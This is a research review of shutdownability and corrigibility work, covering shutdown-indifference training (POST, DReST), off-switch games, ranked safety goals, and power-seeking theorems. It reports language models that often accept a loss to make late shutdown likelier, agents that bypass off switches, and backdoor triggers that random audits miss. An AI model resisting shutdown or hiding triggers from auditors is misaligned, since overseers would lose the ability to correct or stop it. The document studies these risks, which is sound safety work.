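ShutdownMod also measures only what a model does after it receives a request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would score as fully compliant. Such manipulation is much closer to what Orseau and Armstrong set out to prevent, and a test for it would have to give the agent some influence over whether the request is sent.

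## Training indifference to shutdown time: from tables to language models

An agent with no preference about when it is shut down has no reason to manipulate its operator into delaying shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no such preference. Orseau and Armstrong sought similar indifference through the learning rule. Thornley's method changes the reward instead, so it also works with policy-gradient methods.

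### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley calls a complete run, from start to shutdown, a trajectory, and proposes a condition called "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many trajectories that end at the same time, but none between trajectories that end at different times.

"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random. Under POST, an agent that collects coins always takes 6 coins over 5 if both runs last two steps, but chooses at random between 5 coins in two steps and 9 coins in four.

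If the agent valued the two runs equally, adding a sixth coin to the shorter run would make it prefer that run. Under POST, the agent still chooses at random between 6 coins in two steps and 9 in four, so it doesn't value the original runs equally. Giving each run a single score can't describe this behaviour, and economists call such preferences incomplete.

One objection is that random choice is dangerous, because the agent might resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never chooses a length outright, because resistance can fail and an operator who could press the button may decide not to. Every action is therefore a gamble in which each length has some chance of occurring.

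### Why such an agent wouldn't pay to delay shutdown

In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. But for any given shutdown time, the agent makes one more paperclip by allowing shutdown than by resisting it. Resistance only makes late shutdown more likely, and an agent that satisfies POST has no preference between late and early shutdown, so it should allow shutdown. Thornley calls an agent neutral if it never accepts a loss to shift probability between trajectories of different lengths.

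POST alone doesn't imply Neutrality, because it covers preferences between runs, not between gambles over runs. To extend it, Thornley assumes that an agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Together with POST, this rules out preferences between gambles whose possible runs have no lengths in common.

For gambles that have only some lengths in common, the proof also assumes that the agent's preferences don't form a cycle and aren't arbitrary. The second condition means that if the agent ever prefers one such gamble to another, it must prefer a gamble that gives a better outcome in nearly every situation and never a worse one. Suppose there are three equally likely situations, and two of the three count as "nearly every situation". The numbers below are dollars earned in a short or a long run.

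| Gamble | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, short | 3, short | 3, short |
| B | 2, short | 2, short | 5, long |
| C | 1, short | 4, long | 4, long |
| D | 3, long | 3, long | 3, long |
| E | 5, short | 2, long | 2, long |
| F | 4, short | 4, short | 1, long |

The agent would have to prefer A to B, since A is better in two situations and in the third, one gamble gives a short run and the other a long one. For the same reason it would prefer B to C, and so on down to F, which it would prefer to A. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent can't have any preferences between gambles of this kind. A stricter threshold than two in three needs a longer table but leads to the same result.

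Thornley next assumes that an agent never gives anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. For example, if a wheel decides which ice cream flavour you get and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to tilt the wheel. Together with the extended version of POST, this assumption implies Neutrality.

Thornley needs two more assumptions to conclude that the agent never resists shutdown. The agent must never choose an option when it prefers another available one, and resisting must set back the agent's goal at least a little at every trajectory length. Resisting nearly always will, because time, energy and computing power used to resist can't go directly towards that goal.

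There are exceptions. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its off switch simply because that is the best site. It might also treat surviving after it resists as a sign that it is powerful and will make more paperclips later. Resisting would then no longer look worse at every trajectory length.

In a third case, an agent expects a coin toss to decide whether a longer run will earn $3 more or nothing more. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the toss brings the extra $3. If the robot is free, it raises the average earnings in longer runs from $2.50 to $3.33 and changes nothing in shorter ones, so a neutral agent builds it. Thornley argues that the agent wouldn't build the robot if it cost enough, and that an agent indifferent to early shutdown wouldn't pay extra to hide what it was doing.

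Designers have to train POST into the agent. Thornley expects competent agents to meet the conditions about rational choice without special training, but that is a prediction about future systems.

### A reward for varying the length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to instil POST, called DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories). An agent plays the same gridworld for many rounds in a row and can't tell the rounds apart. It can lengthen a round by stepping on a button that delays shutdown. For a coin of value *c*, its reward is

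$$\lambda^{\,n-E/k}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here *E* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is how many of them had the length the agent has now chosen, and *k* is the number of possible lengths. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a round of the chosen length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the longer one ten times in a row gets 0.59 times the basic reward *c*/*m* if it chooses the longer one again and 1.69 times if it switches.

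Two measures track the result. Neutrality, as a score, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length *L*, and usefulness is the share of the available coins *C* that it collects, given the length it chose:

$$N=-\sum_l P(L=l)\log_2 P(L=l),\qquad U=\sum_l P(L=l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C\mid L=l]}{m_l}.$$

When the agent can choose between two lengths, both scores range from 0 to 1. Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each length equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

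Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward has the highest possible score on both measures. Since λ and *m* are positive, collecting more coins at any chosen length raises the reward, so an optimal policy collects as many as it can. Dividing by *m* then makes the reward the same for every length except for the factor with λ, which is larger for lengths the agent has chosen less often. Because the agent can't tell the rounds apart, it can't alternate between lengths and must use the same probabilities every time. Moving probability from a more likely length to a less likely one raises the expected total reward until all lengths are equally likely. Over 64 rounds with λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the expected total is about 19 for an agent that always makes the same choice and about 67 for one that chooses evenly at random.

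### From a table to unseen gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues trained agents with a tabular policy-gradient method. In their main gridworld, a round lasts four moves, or eight if the agent presses a button by stepping on it. An agent trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time and collect a coin worth 3. An agent trained with DReST pressed it about half the time. It collected the same coin when it pressed the button, and when it didn't, it collected a coin worth 2, the best available in a short round.

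Agents trained with DReST came close to the maximum on both measures here, as the theorem predicts. They were also almost perfectly neutral in eight other gridworlds. In one of these, neither kind of agent found the most valuable coin, so both scored well below the maximum on usefulness. The theorem describes optimal policies, and training doesn't always find one, even when the policy is stored in a table.

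The designers also need to know *m*, which is easy to find in a small grid but can take a great deal of computation elsewhere. Thornley and colleagues therefore ran a test without dividing by *m*, in which the coin in the longer round was worth between a hundredth and a hundred times as much as the coin in the shorter one. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11 between the two round lengths, as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. So a rough estimate of *m* may be enough.

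In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) replaced the table with neural networks and tested them on gridworlds that weren't used in training. They used PPO and A2C and trained each agent for 100 million steps.

| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
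| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

If the agents behaved alike in every gridworld, a neutrality of 0.75 would mean a split of roughly 79 to 21. That is well short of even, but POST doesn't require an even split, because Thornley's definition counts any random choice as a lack of preference.

The gain in usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. The agents trained with the ordinary reward were more useful on the training gridworlds, but their scores fell further on new gridworlds. The researchers suggest that choosing at random keeps an agent from fitting its training gridworlds too closely.

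### Language models choosing when to stop

For language models, Cullen and colleagues replaced the gridworld with written questions. In one, the model must analyse a dataset and chooses when it will be shut down and how good its work will be. Its analysis can score 3 or 5 if it is shut down after 50,000 steps, and 7 or 9 if it is shut down after 100,000. A model that satisfies POST chooses at random between the 5 and the 9 and avoids the 3 and the 7.

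They fine-tuned four models on 2,048 such questions, sampling 32 answers to each. The theorem requires that no choice depend on the others, and this holds because the model generates the answers in parallel. On new kinds of task, neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 after fine-tuning with an ordinary reward. These scores come from eight answers per question, a sample so small that a perfectly even policy would average only about 0.90.

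The models scored at least 0.99 on usefulness, but they had scored that high before fine-tuning. The test only measures whether they pick the better piece of work at the chosen length, without requiring them to produce it.

These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported near-maximum neutrality for a language model. On 7 October 2026, Cullen and colleagues announced that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier results. A model that always picks the first option can look perfectly neutral if early and late shutdowns alternate in first place. The researchers repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason before answering. In the new results, neutrality drops by at most 0.06 when the order stays fixed, so most of the randomness does not come from the order of the options.

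### Paying for a later shutdown

In the training questions, a model can choose its shutdown time directly, without giving anything up. Neutrality in Thornley's sense concerns whether a model will give something up to change the odds of shutdown at different times. Cullen and colleagues tested this separately, with 500 questions of a kind the models hadn't trained on. In one, the model is writing a legal brief and can spend time on a script that makes late shutdown more likely.

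| | Leave the odds alone | Write the script |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown at 60,000 steps | 65% | 25% |
| Score if shutdown comes then | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of shutdown at 110,000 steps | 35% | 75% |
| Score if shutdown comes then | 9 | 7 |
| Expected score | 5.10 | 5.50 |

The script raises the expected score but takes away two points no matter when shutdown comes, so a neutral agent would never write it. Cullen and colleagues also wrote 300 questions in which accepting such a loss raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table shows how often the models accepted the loss.

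| Model | Main test, ordinary | Main test, DReST | Low gain, ordinary | Low gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST made the models pay less often, by 5 to 20 percentage points on the main test and by 17 to 27 on the low-gain test. But they still paid in 66 to 93 percent of their answers on the main test, and Neutrality requires that they never pay.

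The proof that POST leads to Neutrality is still valid, so these models must violate at least one of its premises. They may violate the condition illustrated by the ice cream shop. The models pick a length more or less at random when they have nothing to lose by either choice, yet most of the time they give something up to shift the odds. Thornley expects competent agents not to do this, and stronger models may not. Alternatively, the models may still prefer longer runs, only more weakly. That would explain why DReST made more difference when there was less to gain, since an agent with no preference would refuse to shift the odds however much it could gain.

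Several checks count against another explanation for the lower figures, that general randomness pulled every choice towards 50 percent. The DReST models still changed the odds 95 to 100 percent of the time when doing so improved the score at one length or both and lowered it at neither. They changed the odds in only 3 to 8 percent of answers when doing so lowered both the score at each length and the expected score. On the low-gain test, Qwen fell below 50 percent and Granite fell slightly below it, which added noise alone can't explain. Making the untrained Qwen model's sampling more random changed its rate by at most about two points before its answers started to become unreadable. This last check is weaker than the others because no sampling setting made the model as random as DReST did.

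Cullen and colleagues take the results as early evidence that training for POST also moves models towards Neutrality. That is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the change, but an operator couldn't yet rely on these models not to interfere with their own shutdown.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that this kind of training makes agents worse at their work. In the data analysis question, a model that always chooses the later shutdown scores 9, while one that chooses evenly between the two averages 7. Both have a usefulness of 1, because the measure compares each answer only with the best one at the same length. Thorstad points out that the loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. Proportionally, though, an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths still gets at least half the best possible score. With ten lengths, it might get only a tenth.

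Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying tax: whether or not you go to jail, you'll be richer if you didn't pay, so you shouldn't pay. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison by arguing that the tax dodger prefers freedom to jail, while the agent has no preference between early and late shutdown, so its reasoning is consistent. Thornley is right about the agent's logic, but the agent's users usually prefer the longer and more productive run.

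Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected score would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They don't use it because doing well on it would require an agent to prefer longer runs, and such an agent might resist shutdown.

Thornley's main reply is that deployed agents, which choose between gambles, won't pick lengths at random. They will act like someone certain that nothing they do can change when they die, who can still plan ahead. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running, and has a 1 percent chance of being shut down in between. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice, because each option is better at one of the two lengths. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a rule under which the agent adds up its expected utility at each length and ignores how likely each length is. Waiting for the $3 then scores 3 (0 + 3), while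 taking the $1 scores 2 (1 + 1), so the agent waits. Designers can also train the agent to give some lengths more weight than others.

The same rule can make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, honest work earns $1 and carries a 1 percent chance of early shutdown, while theft earns $2 and carries a 99 percent chance. An agent that is still running at the next step earns another $100, whichever it chose. Theft earns $1 more for each possible shutdown time, so a neutral agent steals, even though this lowers its expected earnings from $100 to $3.

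Thornley accepts this as a drawback but considers it limited, because the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it not to steal. Retraining works for mistakes that people notice and can undo. It also depends on the agent being neutral, which the four language models were not.

Thorstad thinks that whether such training is worth its drawback depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it, and that its advocates have overestimated this likelihood. The size of the drawback is also unknown. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure how well neutral agents pursue goals when the score doesn't depend on the length they chose, but so far their language models have only picked outcomes from a list.

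## Corrigibility by ranked goals: from one decision to many

Thornley's agents are meant to accept shutdown because they have no preference about when it comes. Another approach rewards an agent directly for waiting for approval, and makes this reward larger than anything the agent could gain from its task. The aim is corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has proved that the approach works for a single decision, but the theorem for many decisions has conditions that almost no useful agent can meet.

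### The off-switch game

Nayebi's work builds on a small model of one decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what the action is worth.

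Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and is otherwise worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. A human who knows the true value will allow the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options if the human is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot defers because the human knows the action's true value, although nothing in the robot's goal refers to the off switch.

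The result weakens if people make mistakes. If the human makes the right decision with probability *q*, waiting is worth 10*q* − 4, so the robot acts at once when *q* is below 60 percent. A robot that is 95 percent sure of its action defers only to a human who is right at least 95 percent of the time, and one that is completely sure defers only to a human who is never wrong. Not deferring is sometimes sensible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the robot's confidence may be misplaced, and *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* notes that the proof no longer holds if a faulty model gives the robot the wrong probabilities.

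### When each side knows something different

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Nature draws the value of the action and only the human learns it. Real assistants often know things that their users don't, so *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side its own information. In its example, an assistant has code that deletes some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

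| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the two earn 1 on average. They earn 1.75, more than under any other plan, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So an assistant that shares the human's interests exactly and works for a perfectly rational human still bypasses the off switch half the time.

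If the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information can also lead to less deference. In the file example, if the human doesn't know the version, the best possible average is 0.5, which the pair can achieve with an assistant that always asks and a human who always agrees. Once the human learns the version, the best plan is for the assistant to stop asking about legacy code. Giving the assistant less information can also reduce its deference.

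### Five goals in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate goals instead of relying on what the agent and the human know.

| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
| Switch access | Minus any change in the chance that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
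| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, each between 0 and 1 |
| Task | The ordinary reward, between −*B* and *B* |

The agent compares both kinds of change with what would happen if it did nothing. It maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ that decrease down the list. The gaps between the weights must be large enough that success at the task can never make up for a safety violation.

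This example uses the weights 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.1, with *B* = 1 and a low-impact penalty of either 0 or 1. For each row, the table compares the best total an agent can get with the violation and the worst it can get without the violation. The second and third rows assume that the agent waits, and the third also assumes that it tells the truth.

| Violation | Best total with it | Worst total without it | Margin |
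|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without approval, or switching itself off | −1.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Lying | 2.1 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Causing side effects | 5.1 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

In general, the margins are

$$\Delta_1=2\alpha_1-2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5,\quad \Delta_2=2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5,\quad \Delta_3=|c_{\min}|\,\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5,$$

where $c_{\min}$ is the mildest low-impact penalty other than zero. Nayebi proves that if all three are positive, every optimal policy waits, tells the truth, leaves the off switch working and avoids side effects. Switch access needs no margin of its own because waiting never disables the switch.

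The comparison doesn't depend on what the human knows or does, so the paradoxes that Garber and colleagues found disappear. The agent also doesn't have to give up the extra earnings in the file example, because Nayebi's version of the game lets it send messages. It can wait and truthfully report which kind of code it has. The human can then decide with full information, which earns 2 on average.

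Corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a human who approves everything will approve harmful actions too. Nayebi proves that the expected task reward is at least zero if the human shuts the agent down whenever that is the better option, and if shutdown does no harm on average.

Nayebi contrasts the five goals with RLHF, which merges everything into one learned score, and proves that an agent maximising an ordinary single reward can't be fully corrigible in every environment. The weighted sum of the five goals is also a single number, so the protection comes from the weights and the limit on the task reward. If the task reward could reach 100 instead of 1, it could outweigh deference even with a weight of 0.1.

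The proof also assumes that the low-impact penalty takes only finitely many values, so that there is a smallest nonzero penalty. With ten yes-or-no measures, changing one incurs a penalty of only 0.1, which makes the third margin negative. Lowering the task weight to 0.01 raises the margin to 0.08. If the penalty can be arbitrarily small, as it can when the agent's beliefs vary continuously, no positive task weight is low enough. Nayebi suggests counting every impact as at least some fixed minimum. This restores the margin, but then even the slightest side effect counts as a violation, and most real actions have side effects.

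### Small errors in one decision

A trained agent will have imperfect versions of these goals and won't pursue them perfectly. Let $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the learned total score over all possible histories, and $\epsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best one. Nayebi proves that

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)\big(\epsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\epsilon_{\text{model}}\big).$$

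With the weights above, the first bracket is about 1.96. If both errors are 0.01, the combined error is 0.05 and the chance of a violation is at most 9.8 percent. The bound becomes vacuous when the combined error exceeds 0.51.

Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because it also multiplies the error in the total score by ten. If each of the five scores can be off by *e*, the total can be off by 10.1*e*, and the bound is about 79*e* even for a perfect planner. To keep violations below 1 percent, every score must be accurate to about 0.00013 in every history, which gives designers a demanding but definite target.

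### Many decisions

In the longer game, the agent goes through *T* rounds and maximises the discounted sum of its scores. It can also start new agents, which inherit its goals. Waiting now instead of acting may change what happens in every later round, so the proof allows for the worst possible change in all later scores. It requires each margin to exceed

$$\epsilon_0=\frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},\qquad B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5.$$

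With the example weights, $B_{\max}$ is 10.1 and the smallest margin is 0.8, so γ must be below 0.038. Other weights help only a little. The condition on $\Delta_3$ forces α₄ above $\epsilon_0$, and α₃ and α₂ are larger still. The condition on $\Delta_1$ then forces α₁ above $2\epsilon_0$. Adding these up gives

$$B_{\max}>5\,\epsilon_0=\frac{10\,B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},\quad\text{and therefore}\quad \gamma<\tfrac1{11}.$$

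At that discount factor, the effective horizon is 1.1 steps, so the theorem does not apply to an agent that plans even a few steps ahead. Such an agent could still be corrigible.

Nayebi's July 2025 proof gives a higher limit, under which all the conditions can hold together for γ up to 1/3 in the best case, and for larger γ if the designers clip the rewards. But the proof derives this figure by raising one weight at a time, while the weights ranked above it must rise too, which increases $B_{\max}$. Clipping the task reward doesn't help, because the limit of 1/11 holds even when that reward is zero. Clipping all the scores would shrink the margins too. The version Nayebi published in workshop proceedings in February 2026 has the same conditions.

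When the conditions do hold, the bound on violations over the whole run is

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le\left(\epsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+\frac{4\,\epsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac1{\Delta_j-\epsilon_0}\right)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}.$$

The last sum grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The table uses the example weights and γ = 0.03.

| Rounds | Factor multiplying the error | Error at which the bound becomes vacuous |
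|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 227 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 7,590 | 0.00013 |
| 5 | 8.4 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The error allowed for ten rounds is about as small as the rounding errors in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. Better weights can't fix the bound, because with γ below 1/11 the last sum alone exceeds 2.5 billion after ten rounds. Nayebi's online summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, describes the failure probability as growing linearly rather than exponentially, which is true as the errors increase but not as the number of rounds does.

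A better proof couldn't remove this growth while γ stays so small, because the control error is a shortfall in the *discounted* total. At γ = 0.03, acting without approval in the tenth round may reduce that total by only 2.8 × 0.03⁹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so an agent whose planning is off by that much could do it every time.

One of the theorem's two further parts concerns a "control meter" that runs from 0 to 1 as people gradually lose control. In a run of *T* rounds without violations, the chance that the meter rises above λ is at most exp(−λ²/(2*T*)). For ten rounds and λ close to 1, this upper bound is about 95 percent.

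The other part gives a condition for the agent to do at least as much good as immediate shutdown would. The permitted error is proportional to *g* − *B*, where *g* is the lowest expected task reward in any history without violations and *B* is the highest task reward possible. Since *g* can't be larger than *B*, the condition allows no error. The one-step version allows a combined error of up to 0.17 with *g* = 0.5 and the example weights. The results differ because the longer proof compares the agent's work with the most that shutdown could be worth. If designers know that shutdown is worth nothing, *g* can replace *g* − *B*, and the condition allows some error.

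### A reader's objection and a possible repair

A reader of Nayebi's summary doubted that ranked goals can work. The reader argued that an agent that maximises expected values in strict order will in practice pursue only its top goal unless it is certain about everything relevant to that goal, and that such certainty would require a very short horizon. Nayebi replied that the four safety goals are one-step tests. Waiting satisfies deference in the present round whatever happens later, and only the task goal depends on future rounds. The reader accepted that the formal scheme then works as intended, but thought the hard part would be building an AI that really is so short-sighted about its safety goals.

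Nayebi's reply points towards a better theorem than the published one. Suppose that in every round the agent is able to wait, tell the truth and avoid side effects. We can then compare a policy that commits a violation with one that behaves safely in that round *and in all later ones*. The later safety scores can't be any lower, so the agent risks only its later task reward, which is at most

$$\frac{2B\alpha_5\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

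With γ = 0.99 and a task weight of 0.001, this comes to about 0.2, well below all three margins. The ten-round sum falls from more than 2.5 billion to about 10.5. The limit on γ therefore seems to come from how the proof treats the future, not from the idea of ranking goals.

Even with this repair, the bound still multiplies the model error by 4/(1−γ), which is 400. The task weight is also so small that an error of 0.002 in the safety part of the total matters as much as the difference between the best and worst results at the task. An agent with slightly inaccurate safety scores might therefore do its job badly.

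### Is the rest ordinary machine learning?

In July 2025, Nayebi concluded that the remaining challenge was "the ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization", and proposed an existing kind of signal for each goal. These signals could be the probability that a language model assigns to a stop token for deference, tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness, and an ordinary RLHF score for the task. This is the best argument for the approach because, if it is right, developers can measure and improve five quantities instead of just hoping that an agent will accept correction.

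But Nayebi's abstract, even after a revision in November 2025, describes goals learned to a small mean-squared error, which is an average, while the theorems assume a bound that holds in every history. This difference matters a lot for an agent that writes free text. A mean-squared error of 0.0001 still allows the score to be off by 10 in one history out of a million, and an error of 10 is larger than every margin in the example. The agent also writes part of the history itself, so, like InferenceGuard, it will favour messages whose learned score is too high.

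For truthfulness, the proof also assumes a finite formal language and, for each message, a list of the situations in which it is true. Nobody can write such a list for English, so a learned judge would have to replace it, and that judge would have the same weaknesses as the cost model in Safe RLHF.

Nayebi's list of limits in the July version includes some of these problems. The signals for honesty and low impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but agents that use tools for hours will need richer data. The weights need automatic adjustment, for instance when γ approaches 1, although under the published conditions no weights would work in that case. The low-impact goal doesn't yet cover the continuous actions of robots or the vast number of possible actions in writing code. Developers also have to connect the guarantees with policy requirements such as audit trails. The later versions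 drop the sentence about ordinary machine learning, and the February 2026 version cautions that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

### Checking an agent that someone has altered

These theorems cover agents that have the five goals, but an attacker might overwrite those goals. Nayebi therefore asks whether an auditor could determine, for any agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. No program can do this in every case. Given any computer program, we can build an agent that runs it step by step, does nothing else in the meantime, and misbehaves if the program ever finishes. A perfect auditor could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it.

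The result rules out a universal test, but proofs about particular agents are still possible. For example, an agent whose code only ever waits for approval is easy to verify, and the method for building shields checks every state of a finite game. Nayebi therefore lists restricting the kinds of agent as one way around this limit, alongside statistical guarantees and layers of detection and response.

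Nayebi also claims an exception when the number of steps is fixed, arguing that a fast randomised test can then decide whether an agent has *zero* chance of a violation. The test in the July 2025 proof runs the agent many times, adds noise to protect private data, and passes the agent if the estimated violation rate is below 25 percent. An agent that commits a violation in 10 percent of runs would therefore usually pass.

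A stricter test, such as about 3,000 runs without a violation, would be more useful because it would show with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below one in 1,000. But if an attacker has altered an agent to misbehave only when it reads a particular 20-digit code, random testing will almost certainly miss this. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi recommended repeated short audits, which can catch frequent failures. To find a hidden trigger, however, auditors would have to examine the agent's code or weights, or know what to look for.

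## Theorems that predict shutdown avoidance: do the warnings carry over?

Nayebi's theorems guarantee safety under certain conditions. Other theorems predict that agents will avoid shutdown, and people often cite them as a reason to worry about advanced AI. The proofs of these theorems also rely on finite models, so their premises need the same scrutiny.

### Why most reward functions favour staying on

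*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies what is optimal for most reward functions in a finite MDP. Suppose an agent can either shut down or go to one of three states, A, B and C, and stay there indefinitely. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Each of the four states has a fixed reward per step, and the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run. It therefore goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there.

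If the rewards are 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same split. "Most" here means a majority of the ways to rearrange a reward function's values among the states. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can reach at least one other state where it can stay, avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least as many of these arrangements as shutting down.

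The count treats shutdown like any other place where a robot could stay forever. Most reward functions also make it optimal for the robot not to stand forever on any one spot in a room. But the robot can still cross that spot, whereas it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

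Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5. If the agent can move freely between A, B and C, each has a power of 0.75, which is the expected value of the highest of three such numbers.

An agent that heavily discounts future reward may still choose to shut down. Suppose A, B and C lie beyond a corridor that takes one step to cross and gives no reward. The best of them gives a reward of 8 per step, and shutdown gives 5 per step. At a discount factor of γ = 0.5, shutdown is worth 10 and the corridor 8, but at γ = 0.9, shutdown is worth 50 and the corridor 72. Turner and colleagues also prove a version that holds for every discount factor, but it requires a much stricter symmetry between the agent's options.

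The theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" apply only to optimal policies in finite MDPs, although Turner et al. expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. In complex environments, even superhuman agents are rarely optimal.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. It only has to be retargetable, meaning that rearranging the values in its settings can redirect its behaviour. Suppose that for every setting that leads to shutdown, *n* different swaps lead elsewhere, and that no two of these swaps ever produce the same new setting. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead elsewhere as lead to shutdown. In the example, *n* is 3, because shutdown's reward can be swapped with the reward of A, B or C. An agent that shuts down regardless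 of its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The warning also doesn't cover agents that can't find the alternatives. The deep Q-network (DQN) never gets out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards can send it to another room. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword as well as a key, and swapping the rewards for these two items can make it leave the first room to fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable. If so, the warning will apply better to AI systems as they improve, whereas most of the safety guarantees apply less well to larger systems.

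The prediction also depends on whether rewards attach to final outcomes or to the first move itself. Suppose a player has five possible first moves, and only climbing down a ladder keeps the player alive. Most reward functions over final outcomes make the player climb down, but most reward functions over first moves make the player choose one of the other four and die. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents rewarded for the move itself less worrying but also less useful.

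Their theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but they don't see how to apply it when the environment has infinitely many states and the agent can only partly observe it, as is usually the case for a robot.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They assume that a trained agent has learned a reward function that makes its behaviour during training optimal. Many reward functions fit. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted equally well. When the coin was somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the reward functions that fit.

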